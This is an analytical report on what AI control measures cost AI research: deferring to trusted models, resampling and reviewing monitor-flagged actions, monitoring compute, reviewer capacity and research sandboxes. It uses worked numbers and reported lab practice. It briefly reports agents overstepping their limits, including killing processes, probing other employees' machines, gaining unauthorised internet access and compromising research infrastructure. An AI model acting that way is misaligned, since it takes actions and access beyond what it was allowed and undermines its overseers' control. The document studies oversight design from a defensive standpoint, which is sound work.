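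Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimated task length for 50% success but raised it for 80%.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests. These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time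 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. If the strong model fails completely at such work, a weaker model cannot do much worse.

### Why a time horizon is not a research speed

A model's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people, not how long they take the model. So a model with three times the horizon of another does not do research three times as fast. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but does not publish exact times because these vary with the provider and the agent's set-up. A trusted model with a short horizon could therefore be quicker than the strong model on the tasks it can do.

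METR's original tasks are also tidier than most research, and METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Naam argues that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. If so, an older trusted model may lag less in real research than its horizon suggests.

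On some research, though, the gap may be wider. METR also tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from an already highly optimised record and allowing up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would not have led us to expect this. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people need around 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

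Even a good measure of how much a model helps individual researchers would not show how fast a whole programme moves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. But METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures' different baselines alone seem unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI also expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

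Ideally, a developer would estimate how much deferral slows research by giving some teams the strong model and similar teams the trusted one, then comparing how long they take to reach the same result. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 made roughly this comparison, but only for one eight-hour task.

### When to use the trusted model for everything

If a developer defers every step, it is simply using the trusted model alone. Any arrangement with the untrusted model has to do better than this. Let S be the research speedup from the unrestricted strong model, T the speedup from the trusted model alone, and R the retained speedup. The restricted strong model gives a speedup of 1 + R(S − 1), which is greater than T only if

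R > (T − 1) / (S − 1)

With the illustrative speedups used earlier, 3 for the strong model and 1.5 for the trusted one, the break-even point is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25. If the restrictions leave less than a quarter of the strong model's gain, the developer would do better to drop the untrusted model. The table gives the break-even point for other invented speedups.

| Strong model's speedup | Trusted model's speedup | Break-even retained speedup |
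|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.40 |

The weaker the trusted model is relative to the strong one, the lower the break-even point and the tighter the restrictions the developer can accept. If the trusted model contributes nothing, as with GPT-5 on the speedrun, any gain from the strong model is an improvement. As the trusted model catches up, even light restrictions can eliminate the strong model's advantage.

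The break-even point can also rise when the ratio between the two models' speedups stays the same. If the strong model's speedup is always twice the trusted model's, the break-even point is 0.25 when the speedups are 3 and 1.5, and 0.40 when they are 6 and 3. It approaches 0.5 as both increase, because the trusted model alone provides a growing share of the gain. As AI becomes more useful overall, a developer may therefore have to preserve a larger share of the strong model's speedup to justify using it.

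At the break-even point, the developer takes on the risk of an untrusted model but gets no extra research, so it should require the restricted strong model to be faster than the trusted one by some margin. In the twelve-month programme used earlier, the trusted model alone finishes in eight months. If the developer would accept the risk only to save at least another month, the restricted strong model must finish within seven, which requires a retained speedup of 0.36.

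Partial deferral usually stays above the break-even point, because the strong model still does some of the work. Suppose that each model's speedup is the same on every step, that handovers take no time, and that the developer measures the share of deferred work by how long people would take to do it. The programme then takes 4.4 months with 10% of the work deferred, 6 months with half deferred, and 7.6 months with 90% deferred. At 90%, the strong model saves only 0.4 months over using the trusted model alone, so if handovers take more than about twelve days in total, the developer would finish sooner by deferring everything.

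### Whether cheaper models are now close enough

Some evidence suggests that cheaper models now come close to the best ones, which would make the gap matter less. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, tested models on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding datasets and checking facts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 49.9% at five cents per task, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its higher effort setting, scored 55.0% at 55 cents. Both took less than eight minutes on average. The test covers only short tasks and comes from FutureSearch, a company that sells research agents, but handing similar lookups to a weaker model would probably reduce usefulness only slightly.

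The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in most of OpenAI's November launch graphs, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra reach similar top scores to Anthropic's Fable and Opus at a much lower price, though OpenAI chose which benchmarks to show. He adds that the leading models tie on an independent index once Fable 5.2 runs at a more reasonable effort setting. But he finds that Astra often misunderstands what the user wants. Models with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in open-ended research, where a misunderstanding can misdirect days of work. On steps that depend on the researcher's intentions, a weaker but more sensible trusted model might even do better than a stronger one.

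Averages can also hide large gaps between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs slightly less per task at maximum effort. Astra led by 7 points on an index for coding agents. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%, but on DeepSWE, another coding test, Sol led by 72% to 68%. A developer that deferred steps from Astra to Sol could lose a lot of performance or none, depending on which test the steps resembled.

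Small differences in a general score can also correspond to fairly large differences in how long a task a model can handle. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 162 on Epoch AI's capability index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that every five points double the length of tasks a model completes with 80% success. By that rule, Astra's four-point lead corresponds to tasks about 1.7 times as long. Naam distrusts such extrapolations, so the estimate may reflect benchmarks more than a laboratory's work.

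Users seem to notice the difference between stronger and weaker models mostly on hard tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi considers Claude Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic also recommends Opus 5.5 as the default. The preference for the stronger model is clearer when the gap is much larger. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a 2024 model paired with a mid-career engineer.

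A cheap model is not necessarily a trusted one, however. If a company trains a small model with much the same data and methods as its flagship, it may well have the same doubts about both. Estimates of how much usefulness is lost by handing steps to a trusted model should therefore compare the flagship with the best model the developer trusts, which may be a year old.

The break-even point probably also differs between kinds of work. For short lookups, a trusted model may provide nearly all of the speedup, so a developer has little reason to use an untrusted model under restrictions. For long experiments, a trusted model may contribute almost nothing, so even a heavily restricted untrusted model could be worth using. A developer that used one break-even point for all its research would probably restrict the long experiments too much and use the untrusted model for too many of the short tasks.

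## Resampling and reviewing suspicious actions

When an untrusted model does most of the work and a monitor flags one of its actions, the developer can resample the action or have a person or another model review it. Even if the action was harmless, the response can use compute, delay the work and take up reviewers' attention, and the project may end up with a worse action than the one the model first proposed.

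### A run with 25 flags

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions in a 100-hour run and the monitor flags 0.5% of them, or 25. If the developer asks for three new samples each time and uses the least suspicious, the model has to generate 75 more actions, 1.5% of the original number. At 20 seconds per sample, this takes 25 minutes if the model generates them one after another, and about eight minutes if it generates each set of three at once.

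If a person instead reviews each flagged action for 30 minutes while the agent waits, the reviews add 12.5 hours to the run. With the same monitor and flags, the run therefore takes 12.5% longer with review, compared with about 0.4% with resampling.

Much of the delay from review disappears if the agent can do other work in the meantime:

added time = number of flags × review time × (1 − share of the wait spent on useful work)

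An agent that works productively for half of the 12.5 hours it spends waiting for review loses 6.25 hours, and one that does so for 80% of the wait loses 2.5. How much an agent can do while it waits depends on the flagged action. If it is waiting for permission to delete old files, it can carry on analysing results. If it is waiting to launch the experiment that everything else depends on, it may have nothing useful to do. It may also do work that assumes the reviewer will approve the action, and have to discard that work if the reviewer refuses. If the agent works for 80% of the wait but later discards a quarter of that work, the run loses 5 hours instead of 2.5.

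### Why research draws false alarms

Even if the untrusted model sometimes did something harmful, most of the 25 flags would probably be false alarms. If one of the 5,000 actions was harmful and the monitor caught it, the other 24 flags would be false alarms, even though the monitor wrongly flagged fewer than one in 200 harmless actions. When harmful actions are this rare, most flags will be wrong unless the monitor is extremely accurate.

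Suspicious actions are harder to identify accurately in research, partly because many commands are unusual. An experiment may need a modified training library, an odd data format or a model deliberately trained to behave badly. Safety research could be especially prone to false alarms because researchers often have to produce bad behaviour in order to study it.

Monitors flag large jobs because mistakes with them are expensive. A command that reserves 500 processors for two days looks much the same whether or not the experiment needs them. To tell the difference, the monitor would have to judge whether the experiment is worth running, which is itself a research question.

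Debugging may be the hardest case, because engineers normally respond to a failure by stopping processes, changing settings and looking in unfamiliar places. OpenAI's July 2026 account of long-running models describes two incidents that began with a failure. In one, every command hung, and the model tried to kill all the processes it had permission to kill. In the other, a resource had disappeared, and the model began exploring other machines, trying some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged both incidents to be misaligned but of low severity. Killing one stuck process, or checking the user's own machines for a good reason, would have been ordinary debugging. A monitor strict enough to catch the excessive actions would probably flag many reasonable ones too.

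In a long project, the reason for an action can also lie thousands of steps back. An agent might delete a dataset on the fourth day because it found on the first day that the labels were wrong. A monitor that reads only the last few actions would miss that reason. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running models reads the whole trajectory so that it can detect when a series of individually acceptable steps leads to an unacceptable result. The same context could help it recognise harmless actions, though reading the whole trajectory takes more compute.

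### When the flagged action was the necessary one

Resampling works best when there are several good ways to do a step. If an agent proposes to delete a whole folder, a new sample may delete only the temporary files, and the project loses nothing. But if the folder is corrupt and has to be deleted, any sample that solves the problem will probably be flagged too.

Let q be the chance that the monitor also flags a new sample, and suppose the developer stops at the first unflagged sample or after three. The expected number of new samples per flag is

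1 + q + q²

and a share q³ of the flags remains unresolved. The table gives the results for the 25 flags in the illustration if a person then reviews the unresolved ones for 30 minutes each while the agent waits.

| Chance that the monitor flags a new sample | New samples | Flags left for review | Time spent waiting for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31 | 0.2 | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 44 | 3.1 | 1.6 hours |
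| 90% | 68 | 18.2 | 9.1 hours |
| 100% | 75 | 25 | 12.5 hours |

Resampling removes nearly all of the waiting for review when an action is flagged because the agent chose a clumsy command. If the task itself requires actions that look suspicious, the agent still has to wait, and resampling adds a little compute.

The average chance of a second flag can be misleading. If new samples have a 20% chance of being flagged in 15 of 25 cases and are certain to be flagged in the other ten, the average is 52%. Applying that average to all 25 cases would give an estimate of between three and four unresolved flags, but the actual number would be about ten.

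A new sample can also avoid the flag and still be the wrong action. For example, an agent may need to restart a shared service before it can launch a training job. If the monitor flags the restart, the next sample might shrink the job until it runs without the service. The monitor raises no objection and the agent doesn't wait, but the experiment may now be too small to answer the question. If a share w of replacements are worse in this way, and each costs the project h hours, resampling loses more time per flag than a 30-minute blocking review when

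w × h > 0.5

If one replacement in ten is worse, the threshold is five hours per bad replacement. Losing that much time is quite possible in research, where a single failed experiment can take longer. The project may also still need the original step, and if so, the agent will probably propose it again later and be flagged again.

A developer could not detect this loss from the monitor's logs, which would contain only a flag followed by an acceptable action. The developer could estimate it by asking researchers to compare some of the discarded actions with their replacements, without telling them which was which.

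### Checking before or after an action

Resampling requires the monitor to score each action before it runs, because proposing a different command afterwards would not bring back a deleted file or the computing time already used. The agent may therefore have to wait for the monitor at every step.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor checks every action that agents take on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before it runs, usually within seconds. At three seconds per action, these checks would add 4.2 hours to the 5,000 actions in the illustration, ten times the delay from resampling the flagged ones. A developer could avoid much of this delay by letting the agent carry out low-risk actions, such as reading a file, without waiting for the check to finish.

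If the monitor checks actions afterwards, the agent does not have to wait, but the developer can only stop the agent and repair the damage. Qi and colleagues include rollback (returning to an earlier state) among the safeguards that can operate while an agent runs. Rollback works well for code and for files with backups. It does not recover spent compute or unsend a message, and it may discard good work the agent did after the suspicious action. If an alert comes an hour after an action, the agent in the illustration has taken about 50 more, some of which may depend on the first.

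Some problems are found much later than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search for cases of unauthorised internet access did not find one from January until August. By then, a research team could have spent months building on results from the same run.

The developer could also limit advance checks to actions that are hard to reverse. If these make up a tenth of the 5,000 actions, a three-second check on each adds 25 minutes in total. But it isn't always obvious which actions are hard to reverse. Overwriting a partly trained model, for example, may destroy days of work unless someone has kept a copy.

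### The compute that monitoring takes

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring overhead was roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. When they find a possible concern, they escalate it to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute and examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. This design suggests that the overhead varies because part of it grows with the amount of text generated and part with the number of concerns escalated. Research that draws more false alarms will probably take more compute to monitor, even without resampling.

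OpenAI requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement extends to all inference with tools, including everyday research assistance. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute the monitoring covers, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute it adds to OpenAI's research as a whole. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

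The overhead can also depend on the length of the project. Over 5,000 actions, a monitor that rereads the entire history after every 50 actions reads about 50 times as much text as one that reads each action once. If it rereads the history after every action, it reads about 2,500 times as much. The overhead would grow by much less than this, because a monitor can reuse text it has already processed or work from summaries, and the agent also rereads much of its own history. Still, estimates from short tasks could be too low for monitoring whole trajectories that last for days.

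Anthropic has published similar-looking figures, but they cover safety work in general, not monitoring alone. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic's monitoring takes less compute than OpenAI's.

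In the 25-flag illustration, resampling increased the number of generations by 1.5%. If monitoring adds close to 20%, reducing false alarms would save little compute overall, unless it also led to fewer automated investigations. The main reasons to reduce false alarms are to save time and prevent bad substitutions.

### Pauses and the people who end them

OpenAI's August rules let work continue while people look into an alert. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) specifies that they pause the training run or evaluation.

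A false alarm that the teams clear in time therefore takes up to half an hour of their attention but need not delay the research. The delays come from alerts they cannot clear in time. A one-in-ten chance of a five-hour pause loses as much time on average as a certain 30-minute wait, and pausing a large training run can leave much hardware idle. Clearing an alert "conclusively" can also be difficult. It is often easy to see that a command was probably meant to fix a bug, but much harder to rule out every other explanation within half an hour, particularly for the unusual actions that research requires.

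OpenAI's July account describes a different procedure for its long-running models. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect these sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. Handing the session back to the user has an advantage for research, because the person who set the task is likely to know why the agent is trying to delete a dataset or launch a large job, while a security team would first have to find out.

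But the agent stops until the user responds. In the illustration, flags come once every four hours of work on average. Suppose they come at random, and the user clears them immediately but only between nine and five every day. The agent works for eight hours during the day, and then for about four more on average before a flag stops it until morning. It would need about 8.4 days to do 100 hours of work, compared with 4.2 days without interruptions. With a tenth as many flags, it would need about 4.7 days.

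OpenAI seems to have found that its safeguards initially interrupted sessions too often. It made the first version deliberately conservative and has kept tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening protection. It has not published how often sessions paused or how long users took to respond, so we don't know how much time the tuning saved.

A more drastic safeguard, described in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm could then erase the agent's work since its last saved state, so a developer would want false alarms to be extremely rare. At a flag rate of 0.5%, a run of 5,000 actions would almost never finish. According to Mint, Anthropic's platform monitor blocked about one in 47,000 actions in August. At that rate, about 10% of such runs would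 end early if each block ended the task and blocks were independent.

### How many agents people can review

The 12.5-hour delay in the illustration assumes that a reviewer is always free. The next table uses a standard queueing model to show what happens when several agents share one reviewer. In the model, each agent works for an average of four hours between flags, a review takes an average of 30 minutes, both times vary at random, and the reviewer works around the clock.

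| Agents sharing one reviewer | Average time from flag to answer | Time added to a 100-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 4 | 42 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| 8 | 74 minutes | 31 hours |
| 16 | 4 hours | 101 hours |

Sixteen agents would produce four flags an hour if they never had to wait, but the reviewer can resolve only two an hour. The agents therefore spend half their time waiting for review, and the run takes about twice as long as it would without reviews. Adding agents would not speed up the run, because the reviewer is already busy almost all the time.

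Large companies run far more than 16 agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Reviewing each agent's work for five minutes a day would take 2,500 person-hours, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else.

The number of flags that reach people matters more than the number of agents. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If people had spent five minutes on every blocked one, they would have needed about 57 person-hours a day. At the illustrative flag rate of 0.5%, they would have needed more than 13,000. Anthropic's block rate is low enough for people to review every block, but we cannot tell from that rate how many of the blocked actions were harmless or how much research the blocks held up.

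*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary software development of what happens when AI output outgrows human review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months (a staggered difference-in-differences design).

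The average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly figure of 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. In their preferred model, He and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.46 times within developers at the April 2026 level of AI use, but they caution that the exact size is uncertain because people chose when and how heavily to use AI.

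The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without one stayed at around half.

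The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, and could miss defects, incidents or code that is becoming harder to maintain. The data also come from a single company with generous AI budgets and many new code repositories.

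AI-authored changes received less human review, yet they took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merging, after accounting for author, month and size. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay does not seem to come from extra repairs, although they may have been more complex in ways the study did not measure.

The company was not restricting an untrusted model, and its reviewers were looking mainly for ordinary defects, but the study suggests how much a strict approval rule might reduce output. The company kept its output growing partly by letting people review less of it. If it had required the same human review as before for every pull request, and no reviewer could have handled more than before, volume could have grown only 1.5-fold instead of 3.1-fold, an increase less than a quarter as large. The loss would have been smaller in practice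 because reviewers had some spare capacity.

Slow review may delay a blocked agent more than it delayed these developers, because a research agent may need the result of the flagged action before it can continue, whereas a developer can start another pull request while one is waiting. AI companies are also short of reviewers for their own code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

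### Letting models do the reviewing

One response is to automate most of the review as well. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor for coding agents. In the company's internal traffic, fixed rules decide 55% of actions, such as approving file reads by default. A fast, cheap model examines the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a more powerful model, which makes the final decision. At that rate, the more powerful model would review about 300 actions in a run of 5,000.

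This arrangement can save a lot of compute. Suppose that checking an action takes the cheap model 1% of the compute the agent used on it and the powerful model 50%, and that the rules use none. Reviewing everything with the powerful model would add 50% to the agent's compute, while the staged system adds about 3.5%. If research actions were unusual enough that the cheap model escalated 20% of them, the overhead would rise to about 10.5%. Apollo Research measured its escalation rate on its own traffic, so a developer would have to check the rate on its own research workloads.

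Anthropic also uses staged review for work that agents have already done. Mint reports that a separate monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. At an hour each, those 50 would take one person little more than a working week, while spending five minutes on each of the 100,000 would take more than 200 people. Because this review happens afterwards, it doesn't delay the agents, but it can't prevent the original action.

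The time savings can also be large. Suppose that an automated reviewer spends a minute on each of the 25 flags, settles 22 of them and passes three to people for a 30-minute review each. The agent waits 1.9 hours in total, instead of 12.5 hours if people review every flag. But if the automated reviewer wrongly rejects two necessary actions among the 22, and the project loses five hours to each rejection, the total loss is 11.9 hours, almost as much as with human review of every flag.

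Such mistakes could be fairly common in research. If the developer doesn't trust its strongest model to act, it may not trust that model to review either, and a weaker reviewer may not understand why an unusual action is necessary. The reviewer could then reject good actions or escalate so many that people become the bottleneck again.

There is more published data on how many bad actions automated reviewers catch than on how many good ones they block. Anthropic reports that the automatic mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, stops roughly 83% of overeager behaviours before they take effect. A developer cannot work out the loss of usefulness from that figure alone, because a reviewer that rejected everything would stop 100%. The developer also needs to know what share of necessary actions the reviewer rejects. To measure this, researchers could recheck a random sample of rejections and test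 the reviewer on actions they already know to be necessary.

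## Running research agents in sandboxes

Resampling and review mostly affect the few actions that a monitor flags, whereas a sandbox affects everything an agent runs. But published measurements suggest that isolation alone slows most agents only slightly. Getting research to work inside a sandbox seems to take far more time, especially if the developer builds the sandbox after the research has started.

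### What a research sandbox has to supply

A sandbox for a short coding problem needs little more than a programming language, a few files and a way to run tests. In machine-learning research, the agent has to run code it has just written, often on accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips used for training models). It also needs compatible software packages, datasets that may be too large to copy for every job, storage for partly trained models, and logs of overnight runs.

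The storage and logs have to outlast the sandbox. Some systems create a fresh sandbox for each job and destroy it afterwards, which would also destroy a half-trained model unless the job had saved it elsewhere. Results also need an approved way out of the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's changes leave the sandbox only after a separate decision on each file. That may be easy for a coding task that changes five files, but a training project can produce thousands, so the developer would need rules that approve most of them automatically.

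The contents of the sandbox also have to keep changing. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who rejected the idea that the company could simply put its models in a sandbox. The engineer said that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, modify and test environments. According to the Israeli news site ynet, OpenAI also maintains that it cannot disconnect its infrastructure completely, because running and supervising experiments requires some outside connections.

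### How much isolation slows the code

*SideKernel* (2026) explains that sandboxes differ in where they place the boundary. Containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Some programming languages confine a program within the software that executes it. A virtual machine gives each workload its own kernel. A bug in a shared kernel affects every container, so a developer worried about its strongest models would probably prefer separate kernels. *Tracekit Box* uses lightweight virtual machines that start fast enough for every job to have one.

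Another option is gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles them itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured its overhead for agents in healthcare. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, which is small compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. Reading files in sequence took about 20% to 40% longer, but these agents rarely had to wait for files.

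A training job may have to wait for sequential reads. If it spends a tenth of its time waiting for them, reads that take 30% longer add 3% to the whole job. gVisor can also cause problems for build tools, which compile and package software. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that some of these tools depend on subtle details of how the operating system responds, so they may run slowly or fail.

*Airlock* (2026) tested whole tasks by running the same agent software with GPT-6.1 Sol in its sandbox and in a baseline configuration. Model calls took over 70% of the total time in both, so users would notice little of the overhead on the local machine. That overhead was negligible for disk-heavy tasks and higher for network-heavy ones. The model's time per step also differed by 5% between the configurations by chance, for reasons unrelated to the sandbox, and variation of that size could easily hide an overhead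 of a few percent.

Model calls will probably take a smaller share of the time in research that involves long experiments. If they take 70% of the time, a sandbox that slows everything else by 20% adds 6% to the total. If they take only 10%, because the agent mostly waits for training jobs, the same sandbox adds 18%. That 18% may well be too high, since an accelerator can do arithmetic for long stretches without needing the operating system. None of these papers measured a training run that lasted days, so the overhead for such work is still a guess.

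### Starting up, and finding things missing

A start-up delay matters most for short jobs. For example, a 30-second delay is 600 times as long as a 50-millisecond script, but adds only 0.14% to a six-hour training job. The total delay also depends on how often the agent needs a new sandbox. If each of the 5,000 actions in the earlier 100-hour run needed a new sandbox that took five seconds to start, the run would take almost seven hours longer. With a single sandbox for the whole run, the delay would be five seconds.

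Reinforcement learning requires many fresh environments because the model attempts each task several times. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) trained coding agents on 1,600 tasks with eight attempts at each, running 128 isolated environments at a time. One pass through the tasks therefore needed 12,800 environments. If each took 30 seconds to prepare, the total would be about 107 hours of machine time, but only 50 minutes of waiting if each batch of 128 were prepared in parallel.

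Measurements of sandbox start-up time can leave out the slowest part. *AgentBound* (2025) found that its sandbox's only overhead came from starting the container, and considered this negligible in practice. However, it tested small programs that connect agents to tools such as Google Maps, and its measurements excluded downloading packages and installing dependencies. *Readie* (2026) attributes the slow start of existing sandboxes to the need to provide packages and datasets. Its system picks a saved snapshot that already contains most of what a script needs and makes an isolated copy of it. This reduced both start-up time and total time in a test on 15,000 scripts.

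A snapshot helps less when nobody foresaw what the agent would need. Suppose an agent on the 100-hour run finds ten packages missing, and a person takes two hours to check and add each one. If the agent has to wait, the run takes 20 hours longer, which is far more than the measured overheads of isolation would add. Later projects can use the same packages, so this delay should shrink over time, though less for research that keeps moving to new tools.

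Removing a shared service can cause a larger disruption. Many projects may rely on the same package store or experiment tracker, and a developer may remove it because an attacker could use it to move from one project to another. Every project that relied on it then breaks at once. Giving each project its own copy restores the function but leaves more copies to maintain, and researchers may find it harder to compare results across projects.

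Isolation also limits how agents cooperate. Campbell reports that agents in OpenAI's training environment can now communicate only with other authorised agents. If 16 agents each spend an hour discovering that the same dataset has wrong labels, they use 15 more agent-hours than if the first had told the others. Because the agents work in parallel, the project may not finish any later, but the extra hours still use compute. But 16 separate discoveries are better evidence than one that the labels are wrong.

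### One-off and recurring costs

Some of these costs occur mainly once, such as stopping work to build the sandbox, adapting existing code and replacing a shared service. Others continue for as long as the sandbox is in use, such as slower file reads and waiting for new packages. Over a given period,

share of work lost = 1 − (1 − days stopped / days in period) × (1 − slowdown)

If a developer stops work for 14 days to build a sandbox and then gets 5% less done each day than before, output over the first year falls by 1 − (351 / 365) × 0.95, or about 8.6%.

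| Period | Days lost to the stop | Days lost to the slowdown | Share of work lost | Part of the loss due to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 14 | 8.4 | 12.3% | 63% |
| 1 year | 14 | 17.6 | 8.6% | 44% |
| 2 years | 14 | 35.8 | 6.8% | 28% |
| 3 years | 14 | 54.1 | 6.2% | 21% |

After 294 days, the total work lost to the slowdown exceeds the work lost to the stop. A developer that judged its sandbox after three months would mostly see the work lost to the stop, and might greatly overestimate how much isolation reduces its output in the long run. Over several years, reducing the slowdown from 5% to 4% would save more work than shortening the stop by a week.

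If a programme's unrestricted research speedup is 3, a loss of 8.6% reduces it to 2.74, so retained speedup is 0.87. This assumes all research stops for the 14 days. If people kept working at their normal pace without AI, the loss would be 7.4% and retained speedup would be 0.89.

The developer may have to stop work more than once, because a more capable model may need a stricter sandbox or someone may find a serious weakness in the existing one. If it had to stop for 14 days every quarter, it would lose 56 days a year. With the 5% slowdown on the remaining days, it would lose 19.6% of the year's work in total.

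### OpenAI's record from July to October 2026

OpenAI's research in the second half of 2026 is the best-documented case of a laboratory moving existing work into stricter sandboxes. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It also paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

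Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows to the sandbox's restrictions. The sandbox was only one reason for the fall, because OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, which gave it time to harden and test its research environments. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for experiments with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Those runs still used compute, so total usage alone would understate how much ordinary research had stopped.

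On August 7, OpenAI further restricted Astra by requiring it to run in higher-security environments. The company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%, although other models took up most of the freed capacity.

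On August 18, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the new environments, and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. It was moving safety and alignment workloads first. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

The order of migration matters because migrating workloads individually creates a queue. Suppose 200 workloads are paused and engineers can move ten a day. The average wait is ten days. If 40 safety workloads go first, they wait two days on average and the other 160 wait twelve. The total delay is the same, but much less of it falls on safety research.

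The new requirements applied to more than the code that agents write. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for software that an attacker could compromise through model outputs, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and reduced standing privileges (access that accounts keep permanently). These changes could break a researcher's workflow even if the agent's own code was unchanged.

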